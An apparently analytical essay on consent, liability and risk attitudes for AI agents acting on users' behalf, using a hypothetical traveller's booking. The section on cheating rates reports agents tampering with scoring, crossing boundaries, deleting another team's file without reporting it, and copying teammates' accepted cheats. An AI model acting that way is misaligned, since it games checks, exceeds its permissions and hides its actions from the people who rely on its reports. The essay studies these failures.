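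Stein notes an exception for elective procedures such as plastic surgery, where a court can't say what a reasonable person would have chosen without considering the patient's own preferences. Ana's booking is much closer to plastic surgery than to a necessary operation, because sensible travellers would disagree about whether the saving was worth the risk. Under the objective test, she could lose her claim because a reasonable traveller might have bought the ticket, even if she never would have.

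### Must patients be told about AI?

Stein points to a report that a Minnesota health system regularly used AI to help plan when to discharge patients, without their knowledge. She suggests that a defendant who keeps its use of AI secret might be unable to argue that the patient assumed the risks of the AI.

In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu argue that the duty to tell patients about an AI tool should depend on how much harm an error could do and whether the patient could act on the information. Some tools would call for consent, others for a simple notice, and others for neither.

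Joshua Hatherley denies that clinicians have a general ethical duty to tell patients when they use machine learning systems. *Are Clinicians Ethically Obligated to Disclose Their Use of Medical Machine Learning Systems to Patients?* (2025) examines arguments for such a duty based on risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy, and finds none convincing. Hatherley also warns that mandatory disclosure could help hospitals and developers avoid accountability when someone uses a system badly. That worry is reasonable, since a notice can be used as evidence that the patient accepted the risk.

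Some laws already require disclosure. Since January 2025, California has required health providers to label clinical messages written by generative AI and to explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

The approach of Mello, Char and Xu suits AI agents better than a blanket duty to disclose that AI is being used. Ana already knew that an AI was booking her trip, but that didn't protect her. She needed to know about the 20% risk, which she could have avoided by paying $150.

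### Stein's two borrowings

Stein's first proposal is that courts build the disclosure duties of informed consent into assumption of risk. Illinois provides some precedent. Its biometric privacy law requires a company to give written notice that it is collecting data such as fingerprints, say why and for how long, and obtain a written release. One employer that had not complied argued that its workers had accepted the risk by voluntarily taking the job, but a federal court rejected the defence.

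In a lawsuit, this would mean that before the jury considered what Ana knew, the company that supplied her agent would have to show that it had told her about the relevant risk. If it hadn't, the defence would fail, even if its lawyers had evidence that she was an experienced traveller who must have guessed.

Stein expects the defence to arise most often when a user sues for failure to warn, because an AI product can work as designed and still act in ways nobody anticipated. Sellers must warn about dangers they know or should know about, unless the danger is common knowledge. But the user generally has to show that a better warning would have changed her behaviour, which is difficult if she never read the one she was given. A stronger duty to disclose would therefore help more if it also covered where the warning appears.

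Her second proposal is that courts keep the subjective test of knowledge only for people with specialised knowledge or experience. For everyone else, they would ask whether a reasonable person would have known and appreciated the risk. Stein worries that the present test lets users enjoy a new technology while staying unaware of dangers that others understand. Maryland already uses an objective test for open and obvious risks, such as visible ice.

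Stein's test could cost Marcus his whole award. Suppose his car's manual warned that the system sometimes missed stopped vehicles, and the news had reported several such crashes, but he had seen neither the manual nor the reports. Under the subjective test, the defence fails because he didn't know of the risk, and he still recovers $700,000 if he was 30% at fault. Under Stein's test, the jury could decide that a reasonable driver would have known, and he would then recover nothing in a state where the defence bars all recovery.

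The second proposal departs from medicine more than it appears to. Courts use the reasonable-patient standard to decide what a doctor should have disclosed and whether the disclosure would have changed the decision. They don't normally use it to treat the real patient as if she knew something she didn't. The nearest equivalent is the narrow exception in *Canterbury* for commonly known dangers. Comparative fault already deals with a user like Marcus, who perhaps should have known about a danger but didn't.

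Stein replies that a separate defence would still be useful for injuries caused by foolhardiness rather than carelessness. But a foolhardy user normally knows about the danger and goes ahead anyway, so the subjective test already covers them. Stronger disclosure is much easier to justify than presuming that users know the danger.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A user who delegates choices to an AI agrees to a series of acts that nobody can list in advance, while a surgical patient agrees to one named operation. It is hard to imagine a court calling a patient's consent informed if she had signed a form permitting any operation her surgeon thought worthwhile over the next year.

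A company could describe the kinds of risk at the start, for example that the agent may book short connections to save money. That would cover Ana's ticket, but it wouldn't tell her the odds. The company could also disclose each risk when it arises, which is more precise but interrupts the user. Advance descriptions are least useful when the agent deals with other parties. Mukherjee and Chang point out that an agent may interact with other companies' algorithms, and neither the user nor the developer can predict what those algorithms will do.

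Doctors also owe their patients loyalty. Stein draws on the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who observed that a doctor must always act in the patient's interests, while a seller can largely ignore the customer's. This helps explain why doctors must describe alternatives and sellers don't have to.

That reason has little force in Ana's case, because the company behind her agent sells neither ticket and so would not have been advertising a rival by showing her the direct flight. If it earned a larger commission on the cheaper ticket, she would have had even more reason to want the comparison. How much a person needs to be told also depends on the loyalty of whoever is acting for them. A patient can rely on a decent doctor to have already ruled out the bad options, but a user who can't rely on the company in that way has more to check.

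The risk can change after the user agrees, too. An operation normally takes place soon after the patient consents, but an agent may run for years while its developer replaces the underlying model. Medical research is a closer comparison. The federal rules for research on people require consent to include, where appropriate, a promise to tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. A company could similarly notify users when an update substantially changes how often the agent takes a certain kind of risk.

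All of this depends on people reading what they receive, and mostly they don't. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. The terms of service should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. About 98% missed clauses under which they would share data with the National Security Agency and hand over their first-born child as payment.

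These studies show that a company can't reasonably assume users know something just because it was in the terms. The same is true under Stein's objective test if its reasonable person behaves like an ordinary person, because she wouldn't have read the terms either. But the studies concern long contracts, so they don't show that people would ignore one relevant sentence at the moment of choice, such as "One-in-five chance of missing your connection; direct flight $150 more," which takes a few seconds to read.

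### Publishing a track record

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest another form of disclosure, which doesn't require anyone to list the agent's future acts. A developer could offer versions of an agent with different risk profiles and publish the results of each. In their example, users choose among AI travel agents ranging from very cautious to risk-neutral, and see each one's percentage of flights missed, average time spent in airports and distribution of costs. Developers could collect the initial figures from simulations or trial users.

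The model for this disclosure is the information American employees receive when choosing investments for their 401(k) retirement plans. Federal rules require plans to show the past performance of investments such as mutual funds over one, five and ten years, next to a suitable market index and in a format that makes the options easy to compare. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a Charles Schwab table that shows why this works, since a person can see how much more they might lose in pursuit of a higher return without understanding bond markets. From 1970 to 2014, a hypothetical conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14.0%, while an aggressive one returned 10.0% a year with a maximum loss of 44.4%.

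Ana could use a similar table. If all the cautious agent's bookings were direct and all the thrifty agent's were like hers, the thrifty agent would save $30 a trip on average and miss 20% of its connections. The table would have to include both figures, because the average saving alone makes the thrifty agent look better for everyone. Ana would then know the general risk she was choosing, so her choice would be better evidence of consent than clicking to accept the terms of service.

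A report on an agent's record would be evidence about a class of bookings, so an agent with a good overall record could still make a terrible choice on one trip. A user travelling to a wedding may also care about a missed connection far more than the average traveller does. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that these reports suit preset profiles better than agents tailored to individual users, because a tailored agent has no large group of comparable users to report on.

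They propose that, after a bad result, the agent tell the user, "This outcome had a 20% chance of happening", and ask whether to keep making such decisions. That would inform Ana's next booking, but she would get this information only after missing a connection.

The retirement comparison is also imperfect because a plan's administrator makes these disclosures as a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act in the members' interests. An AI company without that duty could choose measures that make its agent look good or compare it with a weak competitor. Independent testing would reduce the problem.

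### What a cheating rate leaves out

Some independent testing already exists. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating included tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

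A difference that large would matter to almost anyone choosing an agent, and it would also matter after an update. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, so a company that replaced Neon with Hydrogen without telling users would more than double the rate of cheating.

Even a low rate of cheating per task adds up. An agent that cheated in 0.8% of its tasks would have about a 15% chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks, if the tasks were independent. At 8.0%, the chance would be about 81%. Users' own tasks may prompt cheating more or less often than the test scenarios do. Users can't easily tell which, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them.

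The rate also doesn't measure how much damage the cheating does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving by severity. About 79% involved negligible or minor harm, 17.1% significant harm, and 3.4% severe harm, meaning critical or irreversible. The reports are unverified, an AI model classified them, and they can't provide a rate because nobody knows how many tasks went well. They are still useful for checking what users complain about. The site labelled only 6.0% of the incidents as reward hacking, its term for this kind of cheating, and 43.4% as overeagerness.

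An agent's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a later problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A figure for an agent working alone could therefore badly understate the risk in a company that runs many agents together.

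Ana would have needed to know how often travelers miss connections when their agent is told to keep costs down, and how much extra a more cautious agent would have spent to avoid that. The cheating rate would measure neither, because her agent followed her instructions and a model that never cheated could have bought the same ticket.

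## Whose attitude to risk the machine applies

Ana's agent bought the cheaper ticket because it was better on average. Another agent with the same figures and the same instruction could have bought the direct flight because it gave more weight to the one-in-five chance of losing $450. Neither agent would have made a mistake, since they would differ only in their attitude to risk. Ana never told her agent her own attitude to risk, so the purchase reflected somebody else's.

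### Two ways to value one ticket

The usual starting point is expected utility theory. Utility is a measure of how good an outcome is for the person choosing. To find an option's expected utility, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

According to the theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest total. If every dollar matters equally to Ana, dollars can stand in for utility. As calculated earlier, the risky ticket is worth $30 more on average than the direct flight. A risk-neutral agent, which ignores how widely the outcomes vary, therefore books the risky ticket.

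The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may also care about the spread of outcomes. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, ranks the outcomes from worst to best. It starts with the worst one, since the person is certain to do at least that well, and then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weighted probability of getting it. Ana's worst outcome is −$450, and the only improvement is the $600 difference between missing the connection and making it. She has an 80% chance of that improvement. Without any weighting, the answer is the same as before:

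−$450 + 0.8 × $600 = +$30

Buchak replaces 0.8 with r(0.8), where the function r describes the person's risk attitude. Her working example squares the probability, so r(p) = p²:

−$450 + 0.64 × $600 = −$66

An agent with this weighting buys the direct flight. It still puts the chance of making the connection at 80%, but that chance counts for less in the total. An exponent above 1 makes an agent cautious, and one below 1 makes it bold. (The appendix of Clatterbuck and colleagues states this the wrong way round, although its worked example is correct.)

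The risk-neutral agent would accept any layover with less than a 25% chance of a missed connection. With the squared weighting, the limit falls to about 13%. Ana's ticket has a 20% chance, so the risk-neutral agent would accept it and an agent using the squared weighting would refuse it. Even mild caution, with an exponent of 1.3, is enough to refuse it.

Expected utility theory can also justify refusing. If Ana's bank account is nearly empty, losing $450 might be more than four times as bad for her as saving $150 would be good, and the ticket's expected utility would then be negative. Economists often explain caution this way, as a result of each extra dollar mattering less than the one before. But that explanation can't account for a pattern the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, which involves two pairs of bets:

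| Bet | What it pays |
|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain |
| B | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| C | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing |
| D | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. In expected utility theory, with the utility of nothing set at zero, anyone who prefers A to B must value an 11% chance of $1 million above a 10% chance of $5 million, because the other 89% is the same in both bets. Anyone who prefers D to C must value those two chances the other way round, so no set of utilities allows both preferences. Buchak's theory does allow both. For example, if $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million, the squared weighting gives A a value of 1 and B 0.990, while D gets 0.020 and C 0.012.

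Defenders of expected utility reply that the common pattern is a mistake. They derive their theory from axioms that look hard to deny, and they point out that people who follow it do better in the long run. The long-run argument has some force for a frequent traveller, because over 100 bookings like Ana's, the cheaper tickets would leave her worse off overall only about 9% of the time. It has much less force for one trip to her sister's. Philosophers still disagree, and a developer can't resolve the question for Ana by calling one of the two tickets irrational.

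The developer therefore has to choose a risk attitude or ask the user for one, and making the agent risk-neutral is itself a choice. In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, a talk on work in progress, the philosopher Johanna Thoma observes that designers usually have a system maximise the expected value of a function measuring how well it meets its goals. Such a system can't be cautious about how well it meets those goals, even where a thoughtful human would be.

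### Proxy or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for setting an agent's risk attitude. In the proxy model, the agent represents its user and copies her risk attitude, as an executor tries to do what the client would have done. In the tool model, the developer sets the risk attitude, or at least its limits, and the user picks from the options the developer offers. The menu of travel agents with published track records is an example of the tool model. Mixed designs are possible, such as an agent that copies its user's risk attitude but won't exceed a fixed level of risk.

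The choice between the tool model and the proxy model depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a cautious saver discovers that her financial adviser put her pension into an investment that was unlikely to pay off but did. If she is cautious only because caution usually protects her money, she has lost nothing she values. If she also cares about how other people handle her money, the adviser acted against her values even though the investment made her richer. The tool model suits the first view and the proxy model suits the second. On either view, she can object that the adviser didn't ask her.

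Consent also depends on different things under the two models. A user who knowingly asks for a proxy permits the agent to do what she would have done. Her permission covers a risky ticket only if she would have bought it herself, so it depends on how accurately the agent copies her, which she can't easily check. A user who picks a tool permits the range of risks she was told about, so her consent depends on the quality of the description she read. The agent doesn't have to resemble her, so a nervous traveller can knowingly pick one that takes more risks to save money.

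Limits set by the developer raise a different problem because they take choices away from the user. An investment agent that put all of its user's savings into lottery tickets would be reckless even if the user had asked for it, and Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers may refuse to offer one. Such a refusal doesn't expose the user to any risk, but developers need a stronger justification for it when the risk she wants to take is more ordinary.

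When nobody has asked the user about their attitude to risk, Buchak says the decision-maker should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a driver who finds that the rear seatbelts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without fixing the belts, but can fix them and arrive late without asking, even if every passenger would have preferred to skip the repair.

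By this principle, Ana's agent should have bought the direct flight. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle covers the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them gains. An overcautious financial planner can cost a client a lot of money over thirty years. A cautious default would also have made Ana pay an extra $150 on every trip after she had asked to keep the cost down, again without asking her. Caution is still the better default when there is a risk of a single large loss, because a user can recover from many small overpayments more easily than from one disaster. The case for it is weak when Ana is making a cheap purchase that she repeats every week.

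### Measuring a person's attitude to risk

Under either model, somebody has to find out how much risk the user wants. Developers can ask her, watch what she does or test her with lotteries.

Asking about particular events works badly, because people misremember how often they have missed a flight and tend to flatter themselves. A general question works better. The economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general tendency. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose sorting users into five classes by their answer on a scale from 0 to 10. In their illustration, an agent for someone who answers 0 or 1 plans to reach the airport six hours before an international flight, and an agent for someone who answers 9 or 10 allows one hour. The user's answer alone doesn't show whether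 a 20% chance of a missed connection is acceptable, so an expert or data from other travellers has to supply the link between the number and the behaviour.

Records of past behaviour cover real choices, often of the kind the agent will make, but they rarely show what else the person considered. If Ana has always flown direct, she may be cautious, her employer may have been paying, or there may have been no other flights.

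Lottery tests are more systematic. A well-known one, published by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in 2002, gives participants a list of choices between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, each lottery has a 10% chance of paying its higher prize, and that chance rises by ten percentage points with each row. A risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery in the first four rows and the riskier one after that. Depending on the version of the test, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse.

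A travel agent could ask a similar question about two routes. One has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and otherwise takes 16. The other has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and otherwise takes 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either.

Methods of measuring attitudes to risk often give different results for the same person. People act differently when they choose between two lotteries than when they name a price for each. Participants' ranking by caution also changes, so the most cautious person on one test may be far from the most cautious on another. A developer couldn't correct this by raising or lowering everyone's score by the same amount.

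One reason is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and wording can move that point. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes for an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When it was described in terms of the 400 who would die, 78% preferred the gamble. An agent could likewise present Ana's choice as a way to save $150 or as a chance of losing $450, and her answer might depend on which description it used.

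A person's attitude to risk also varies from one part of life to another. Dohmen's team found that people's answers about risk in areas such as driving, health and money had correlations of about 0.5. A single underlying trait could explain roughly 60% of the variation, so someone can still risk missing flights while keeping all her savings in cash.

Most of these tests use imaginary money, which biases the results. Holt and Laury ran their lotteries with both real and hypothetical prizes. People were more cautious when the money was real, and their caution increased as the prizes grew. When the prizes were hypothetical, their size made little difference. Participants apparently couldn't imagine how they would act with a large sum really at stake. An agent configured from answers about imaginary money would therefore tend to take more risks than its user would, especially on her most expensive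 decisions.

### How closely language models match a person

A language-model agent acquires a risk attitude in training, even if its developer never chose a weighting like Buchak's r. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models in an investment task and found all of them risk-averse, to differing degrees. The estimates changed with the prompt. Developers who leave a model's risk attitude to chance could instead choose one and instill it through further training.

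Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people the same three tasks: flying a simulated drone through wind, assessing patients' urgency and investing money. Participants rated the danger as well as deciding what to do, so the researchers could distinguish misjudging a danger from being willing to accept it. Five of the models kept nearly the same order, from most to least cautious, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. This is weak evidence that models have a stable risk attitude, because it depends on ranking five models after leaving out the exception.

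The models also clustered near the human average, while the people ranged from very cautious to very bold. Six models would probably cover a narrower range than 100 people simply because there are fewer of them. But if the pattern holds more widely, very cautious or very bold users could try every major agent without finding one whose default attitude to risk suits them.

Telling a model about its user doesn't necessarily make its choices match that user's attitude to risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested two small models on 400 AI-written descriptions of imaginary people. One model labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. On the harder task of choosing between lotteries and sure sums on behalf of these people, both models gave answers that barely differed by sex or age. If an agent did apply the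 stereotype that women are cautious, Ana might get the direct flight because she is a woman, which would be no more her own choice than the layover was.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared answers simulated by language models with those of real people in four lottery surveys. GPT-4o and o1-mini both gave more cautious answers than the real respondents, and switching between English and Chinese changed the results. Those models are now old, and o1-mini, which was built to reason before answering, came closer to the real data than GPT-4o did.

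The best evidence about real individuals comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026). The paper begins with a traveller much like Ana, who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. In the experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They later made 13 new choices, and the researchers checked how many of these Claude Opus 4.5 could predict. Participants could win real money from both their own choices and the agent's.

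| What the model knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

A standard economic model fitted to the same earlier choices scored 75%, so Claude used the information about as well as that model did. Nobody could expect 100%, since people don't always choose the same way twice. But knowing 13 earlier choices raised Claude's accuracy by only nine percentage points, and on the harder pairs it was right 69% of the time. A proxy that departs from its user's choice about one time in four is a weak basis for saying that she agreed to whatever it did.

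The instructions did worse mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from a participant's earlier choices, accuracy rose to 73%. The gap between instructions and choices was widest for people who often showed patterns like the one Allais described. Ellis and Huang also asked participants whether the agent with their instructions or the one with their choices should act for them. When one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance.

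This complicates consent, because a user's past choices predict her better than her written instructions do, but only the instructions tell the agent what to do. The participants at least knew that the agent would use their choices. If an agent studies a shopper's old receipts without telling her, it has evidence about her but no instruction from her. When the instructions and the earlier choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Few users would know about this difference when they chose a model.

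As a sensible compromise, the agent could draft a short description of the user's attitude to risk from her past choices and ask her to correct and approve it. The description would be nearly as accurate as the record of those choices, and she would have agreed to it.

### Settings that a default should not decide

Jason Millar, who writes on the ethics of engineering, argues that users should make some choices explicitly even if a designer could guess them correctly. Millar's main example is an implantable defibrillator, a device in the chest that detects dangerous heart rhythms and corrects them with a shock. Jane, a patient facing decisions about the end of her life, has one and can't turn it off directly. A shock that would once have saved her may now only prolong her dying. Leaving the device on or turning it off therefore answers a moral question, which is whether it should still deliver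 that shock.

Millar compares the defibrillator to a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient. Both are moral proxies, and the relative is supposed to follow the patient's wishes. If an engineer or a doctor decides when the device stays on, it acts as their proxy instead of Jane's. Millar considers this paternalistic even if they choose what Jane would have chosen, because she had no part in the decision. A user who doesn't know that someone made a moral choice for her by setting a default has not given informed consent to that choice. Designers should therefore tell users which settings involve moral choices, require users to choose each one explicitly, and make those choices easy to change.

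Letting a patient turn off her own device carries a safety risk, since she might do it by accident or in a moment of despair. Millar accepts safeguards against accidents. But when a competent patient has deliberately decided to turn the device off, making her go through a gatekeeper can be as objectionable as putting one between her and a human proxy.

The argument applies only partly to AI agents. Jane's device has one switch with a fairly clear meaning, while Ana's agent makes hundreds of small choices, most of which don't matter morally. But the argument is strong for the few settings that could change a user's life, such as how much of her pension an agent may risk. A developer could keep the investing feature switched off until the user picks a limit, so that no default would apply. She might still click the middle option to get past the screen. It is a separate question whether even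 a careful choice would bind her later.

### One rescue or a hundred

Thoma takes the term "moral proxy" from Millar and asks whose proxy the machine should be. Suppose an automated rescue centre has one team and two accidents. Sending the team to the first will certainly save one person. Sending it to the second has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, which averages 1.5 people saved. A human coordinator might still choose the certain rescue, and few people would call that irrational or wrong. Anyone who finds the gamble clearly better can lower its chance of success to 34%, so that it saves 1.02 people on average, only slightly more than the certain rescue.

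Suppose a designer has to write one rule for 100 independent cases like the original. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that gambling saves fewer than 100 at less than 0.5%. The actual figure is about 0.04%, since at least 67 of the 100 gambles would have to fail. Caution that seemed reasonable in one case looks very hard to defend here, because it almost certainly means dozens more deaths.

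Thoma gives a second example with smaller risks, of a kind machines would encounter more often. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in the lane to avoid the worst outcome, two deaths. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

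The individual user and the designer agree about the odds and the value of each life, but they disagree about how much risk to take because their decisions differ in scale. A user such as a coordinator may face such a choice once in a career, and her decision does not affect other cases, whereas a designer's rule applies to every case. A machine that acts as the user's proxy may therefore need to be cautious, while one that acts as the designer's proxy should be risk-neutral in each case.

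Thoma sees reasons to apply the user's attitude to risk and reasons to apply the designer's. She favours the user's because reasonable people disagree about risk, and a technology company is poorly placed to impose one answer on all of them. Users also decide whether to run the machine at all, and have to live with the memory of what it does. She rejects the simpler argument that imposing a risk attitude on users is paternalistic, because that argument assumes the decision was theirs to make. The case for the designer's attitude is that the designer's rule has consequences across all the cases it covers, and it would be strange to ignore them. Somebody also has to consider how large numbers of machines will interact.

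Thoma thinks it doesn't help to say that users and designers share the decision. People who share a decision can negotiate about what to do only once they agree on what they are deciding. Here the user is deciding about a single rescue and the designer about a hundred, and a compromise between their answers wouldn't show which description was right. Sharing the decision also makes blame harder to assign, since it seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a choice that makes sense only from the designer's position, or the reverse.

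One reply starts from the people who need rescuing. Suppose four people know they will be in the two accidents but don't know which of them will be alone. Each has a 25% chance of survival if the centre always chooses the certain rescue and a 37.5% chance if it always gambles. Each of them will either live or die, so even the most cautious has reason to prefer the better odds. They would all agree to the designer's rule beforehand, and that seems a stronger reason to adopt it than the size of the total. The coordinator's caution matters less because her life isn't at risk.

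The same reasoning gives a different result for Ana. If 10,000 travellers took tickets like hers, the company could be almost certain that they would save about $300,000 overall. But around 2,000 of them would each lose $450, and the other travellers' savings wouldn't compensate them. Adding up the bookings removes the company's risk, but Ana still faces a 20% chance of losing $450, so it gives the company no reason to replace her risk attitude with its own.

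The company could change that by pooling the risk. Each traveller would save $150 on the fare and pay $120 of it into a fund, which would cover the $600 cost of a missed connection for the one in five who missed theirs. Everyone would keep $30, less administrative costs, whether or not they made the connection, so a cautious traveller would have no financial reason to refuse. She would still need to know about the layover, because she could miss an evening with her sister and the fund would cover only the money.

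## Whether a setting made in advance counts as consent

A company could ask Ana once how much risk she accepts and apply her answer, called a pre-commitment setting, to every later booking. This would spare her the interruptions, and each purchase would reflect her attitude to risk rather than the developer's. But months may pass between her answer and a booking, and the same number would apply to trips she hadn't imagined when she chose it.

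### Permission, waiver and self-binding

A setting can authorise later acts. If Ana allows tickets with up to a 25% chance of a missed connection, the agent may buy tickets it would otherwise have no right to buy. Her permission need only meet the ordinary conditions of consent: she must have capacity, be informed and choose voluntarily, and the purchase must fall within what she allowed.

A company may also want to treat the setting as a waiver of Ana's later claims. Suppose the agent estimates the risk at 20% but overlooks a change of terminal, and the true figure is 50%. Ana accepted risks only up to 25%, so she never authorised that ticket, even if the mistake was honest. The company would need a waiver to make her bear the loss from the agent's carelessness, and a slider about layovers doesn't mention carelessness. Similarly, a patient who consents to an operation accepts the risks of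 competent surgery but can still sue a careless surgeon.

Locking the setting until December would let Ana's January decision override what she wants in June. Even if she was well informed in January, that can't justify the lock, since she may know more by June. There must be a separate reason to give her earlier decision priority.

A user can do any one of these without the others. Someone who blocks their own agent from gambling sites has bound themselves without authorising anything. Ana authorises purchases when she gives a permission she can cancel with one tap, but this binds nobody. A company that answers every complaint with "you chose 25%" is treating a permission as if it were a waiver or a lock.

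### A funeral in June

Suppose Ana moves the slider to 25% in January with visits to her sister in mind, after reading that a missed connection usually costs about $600. In June her aunt dies, and she tells the agent to get her to the funeral on Friday morning. The agent finds a direct flight and a connecting one, which costs $150 less but carries a 20% chance of a missed connection. Because 20% is within her limit, the agent buys the connecting flight, and she misses the funeral.

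In money, this ticket is as good as her original one, worth $30 more than the direct flight on average. But if missing the funeral is worse for Ana than losing another $150, the ticket is a bad bet. If it is as bad as losing $5,000, the highest risk worth taking to save $150 falls from 25% to under 3%, even for someone who is risk-neutral:

$150 ÷ ($600 + $5,000) ≈ 2.7%

The agent's choice fell outside the scope of Ana's consent. In January she agreed to a 25% chance of losing a few hundred dollars and a night's sleep, and the agent applied that figure to a different kind of loss. Her consent was otherwise valid. She had the capacity to choose, and nobody pressured her. She didn't know about the funeral, but nobody could have told her, and people often consent validly without knowing what will happen. A traveller who buys a non-refundable ticket, for example, accepts that she may fall ill.

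The company could reply that the setting covered all trips, and that Ana knew about the funeral when she gave the June instruction. This is a good reply if she remembered the setting, because she had in effect renewed it for this trip. If she had forgotten it, her silence in June doesn't count as any consent beyond her choice in January. The agent had her limit and the reason for her trip, and could have asked her one question, whether the setting should apply this time.

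The 25% ceiling also doesn't specify how much Ana must save, so it would permit a 24% risk to save $5, a purchase that loses $139 on average. And it applies to only one trip at a time. Over ten independent trips at the limit, she would have about a 94% chance of missing at least one connection, and accepting a 25% risk once doesn't clearly mean accepting that. A better setting would include the loss as well as the probability, for example "up to 25% if the most I can lose is $600, and otherwise ask me".

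### Anaesthetics, sexual consent and advance directives

Surgical patients give consent in advance. A patient may agree to an operation on Monday and be under anaesthetic when the surgeon performs it on Tuesday, unable to agree or object. Her consent still holds while she is unconscious, and so do its limits. Anna Mohr consented to surgery on one ear, so her surgeon committed a battery by operating on the other.

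Canadian law does not extend this reasoning to sex. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. J.A.* (2011), a man had, with his partner's agreement, choked her until she lost consciousness, then performed sexual acts on her. He argued that she had consented to those acts beforehand. Ontario's appeal court had ruled that people can consent in advance to sex while asleep or unconscious, according to Xtra Magazine's *Supreme Court rules in advance-consent-to-sex case*. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, and restored his conviction. It held that consent must be active throughout every phase of sexual activity, so an unconscious person can't give it, even if she agreed earlier.

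ABlawg's *Consciousness and Consent in Sexual Assault Cases* points out that judges on both sides appealed to the woman's sexual autonomy. The majority thought her autonomy included the power to stop at any moment, while the dissenters thought the ruling overrode a choice she had made and never withdrawn.

A patient under anaesthetic can't stop the surgeon either, so the power to stop can't fully explain the difference. Part of the difference is legal, because the Canadian court was interpreting a criminal statute about sexual activity, not consent in general. Part is practical, because surgery serves the patient's interests and other staff can see if the surgeon goes too far, while a sexual partner has desires of his own and usually no witness. Most people would add that sex matters morally in a way that depends on both people wanting it at the time, which isn't true of having an appendix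 removed.

Buying an airline ticket is closer to having an appendix removed, so *J.A.* gives no reason to think that consent to purchases must be continuous. But surgical patients consent in advance because nobody can ask them once they are asleep, whereas the agent can message Ana before it books. The reason for relying on her January answer is convenience, which is good enough for a routine booking but much weaker for a trip to a funeral.

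English law on advance medical decisions comes closest to her problem. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult can refuse a treatment in advance, and doctors must respect the refusal after she loses the capacity to decide. The refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances she did not anticipate have arisen and would have affected her decision. To refuse treatment that would keep her alive, she must also have signed a witnessed document saying that her refusal stands even if her life is at risk.

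By analogy, Ana's setting would not cover the funeral, because she hadn't anticipated it and it would plainly have changed her answer. A company that wants a setting to cover grave losses would have to get her to say so expressly. The Act also lets people refuse treatment in advance but not demand it, and online consent law has the same asymmetry.

### Ticked boxes and browser signals

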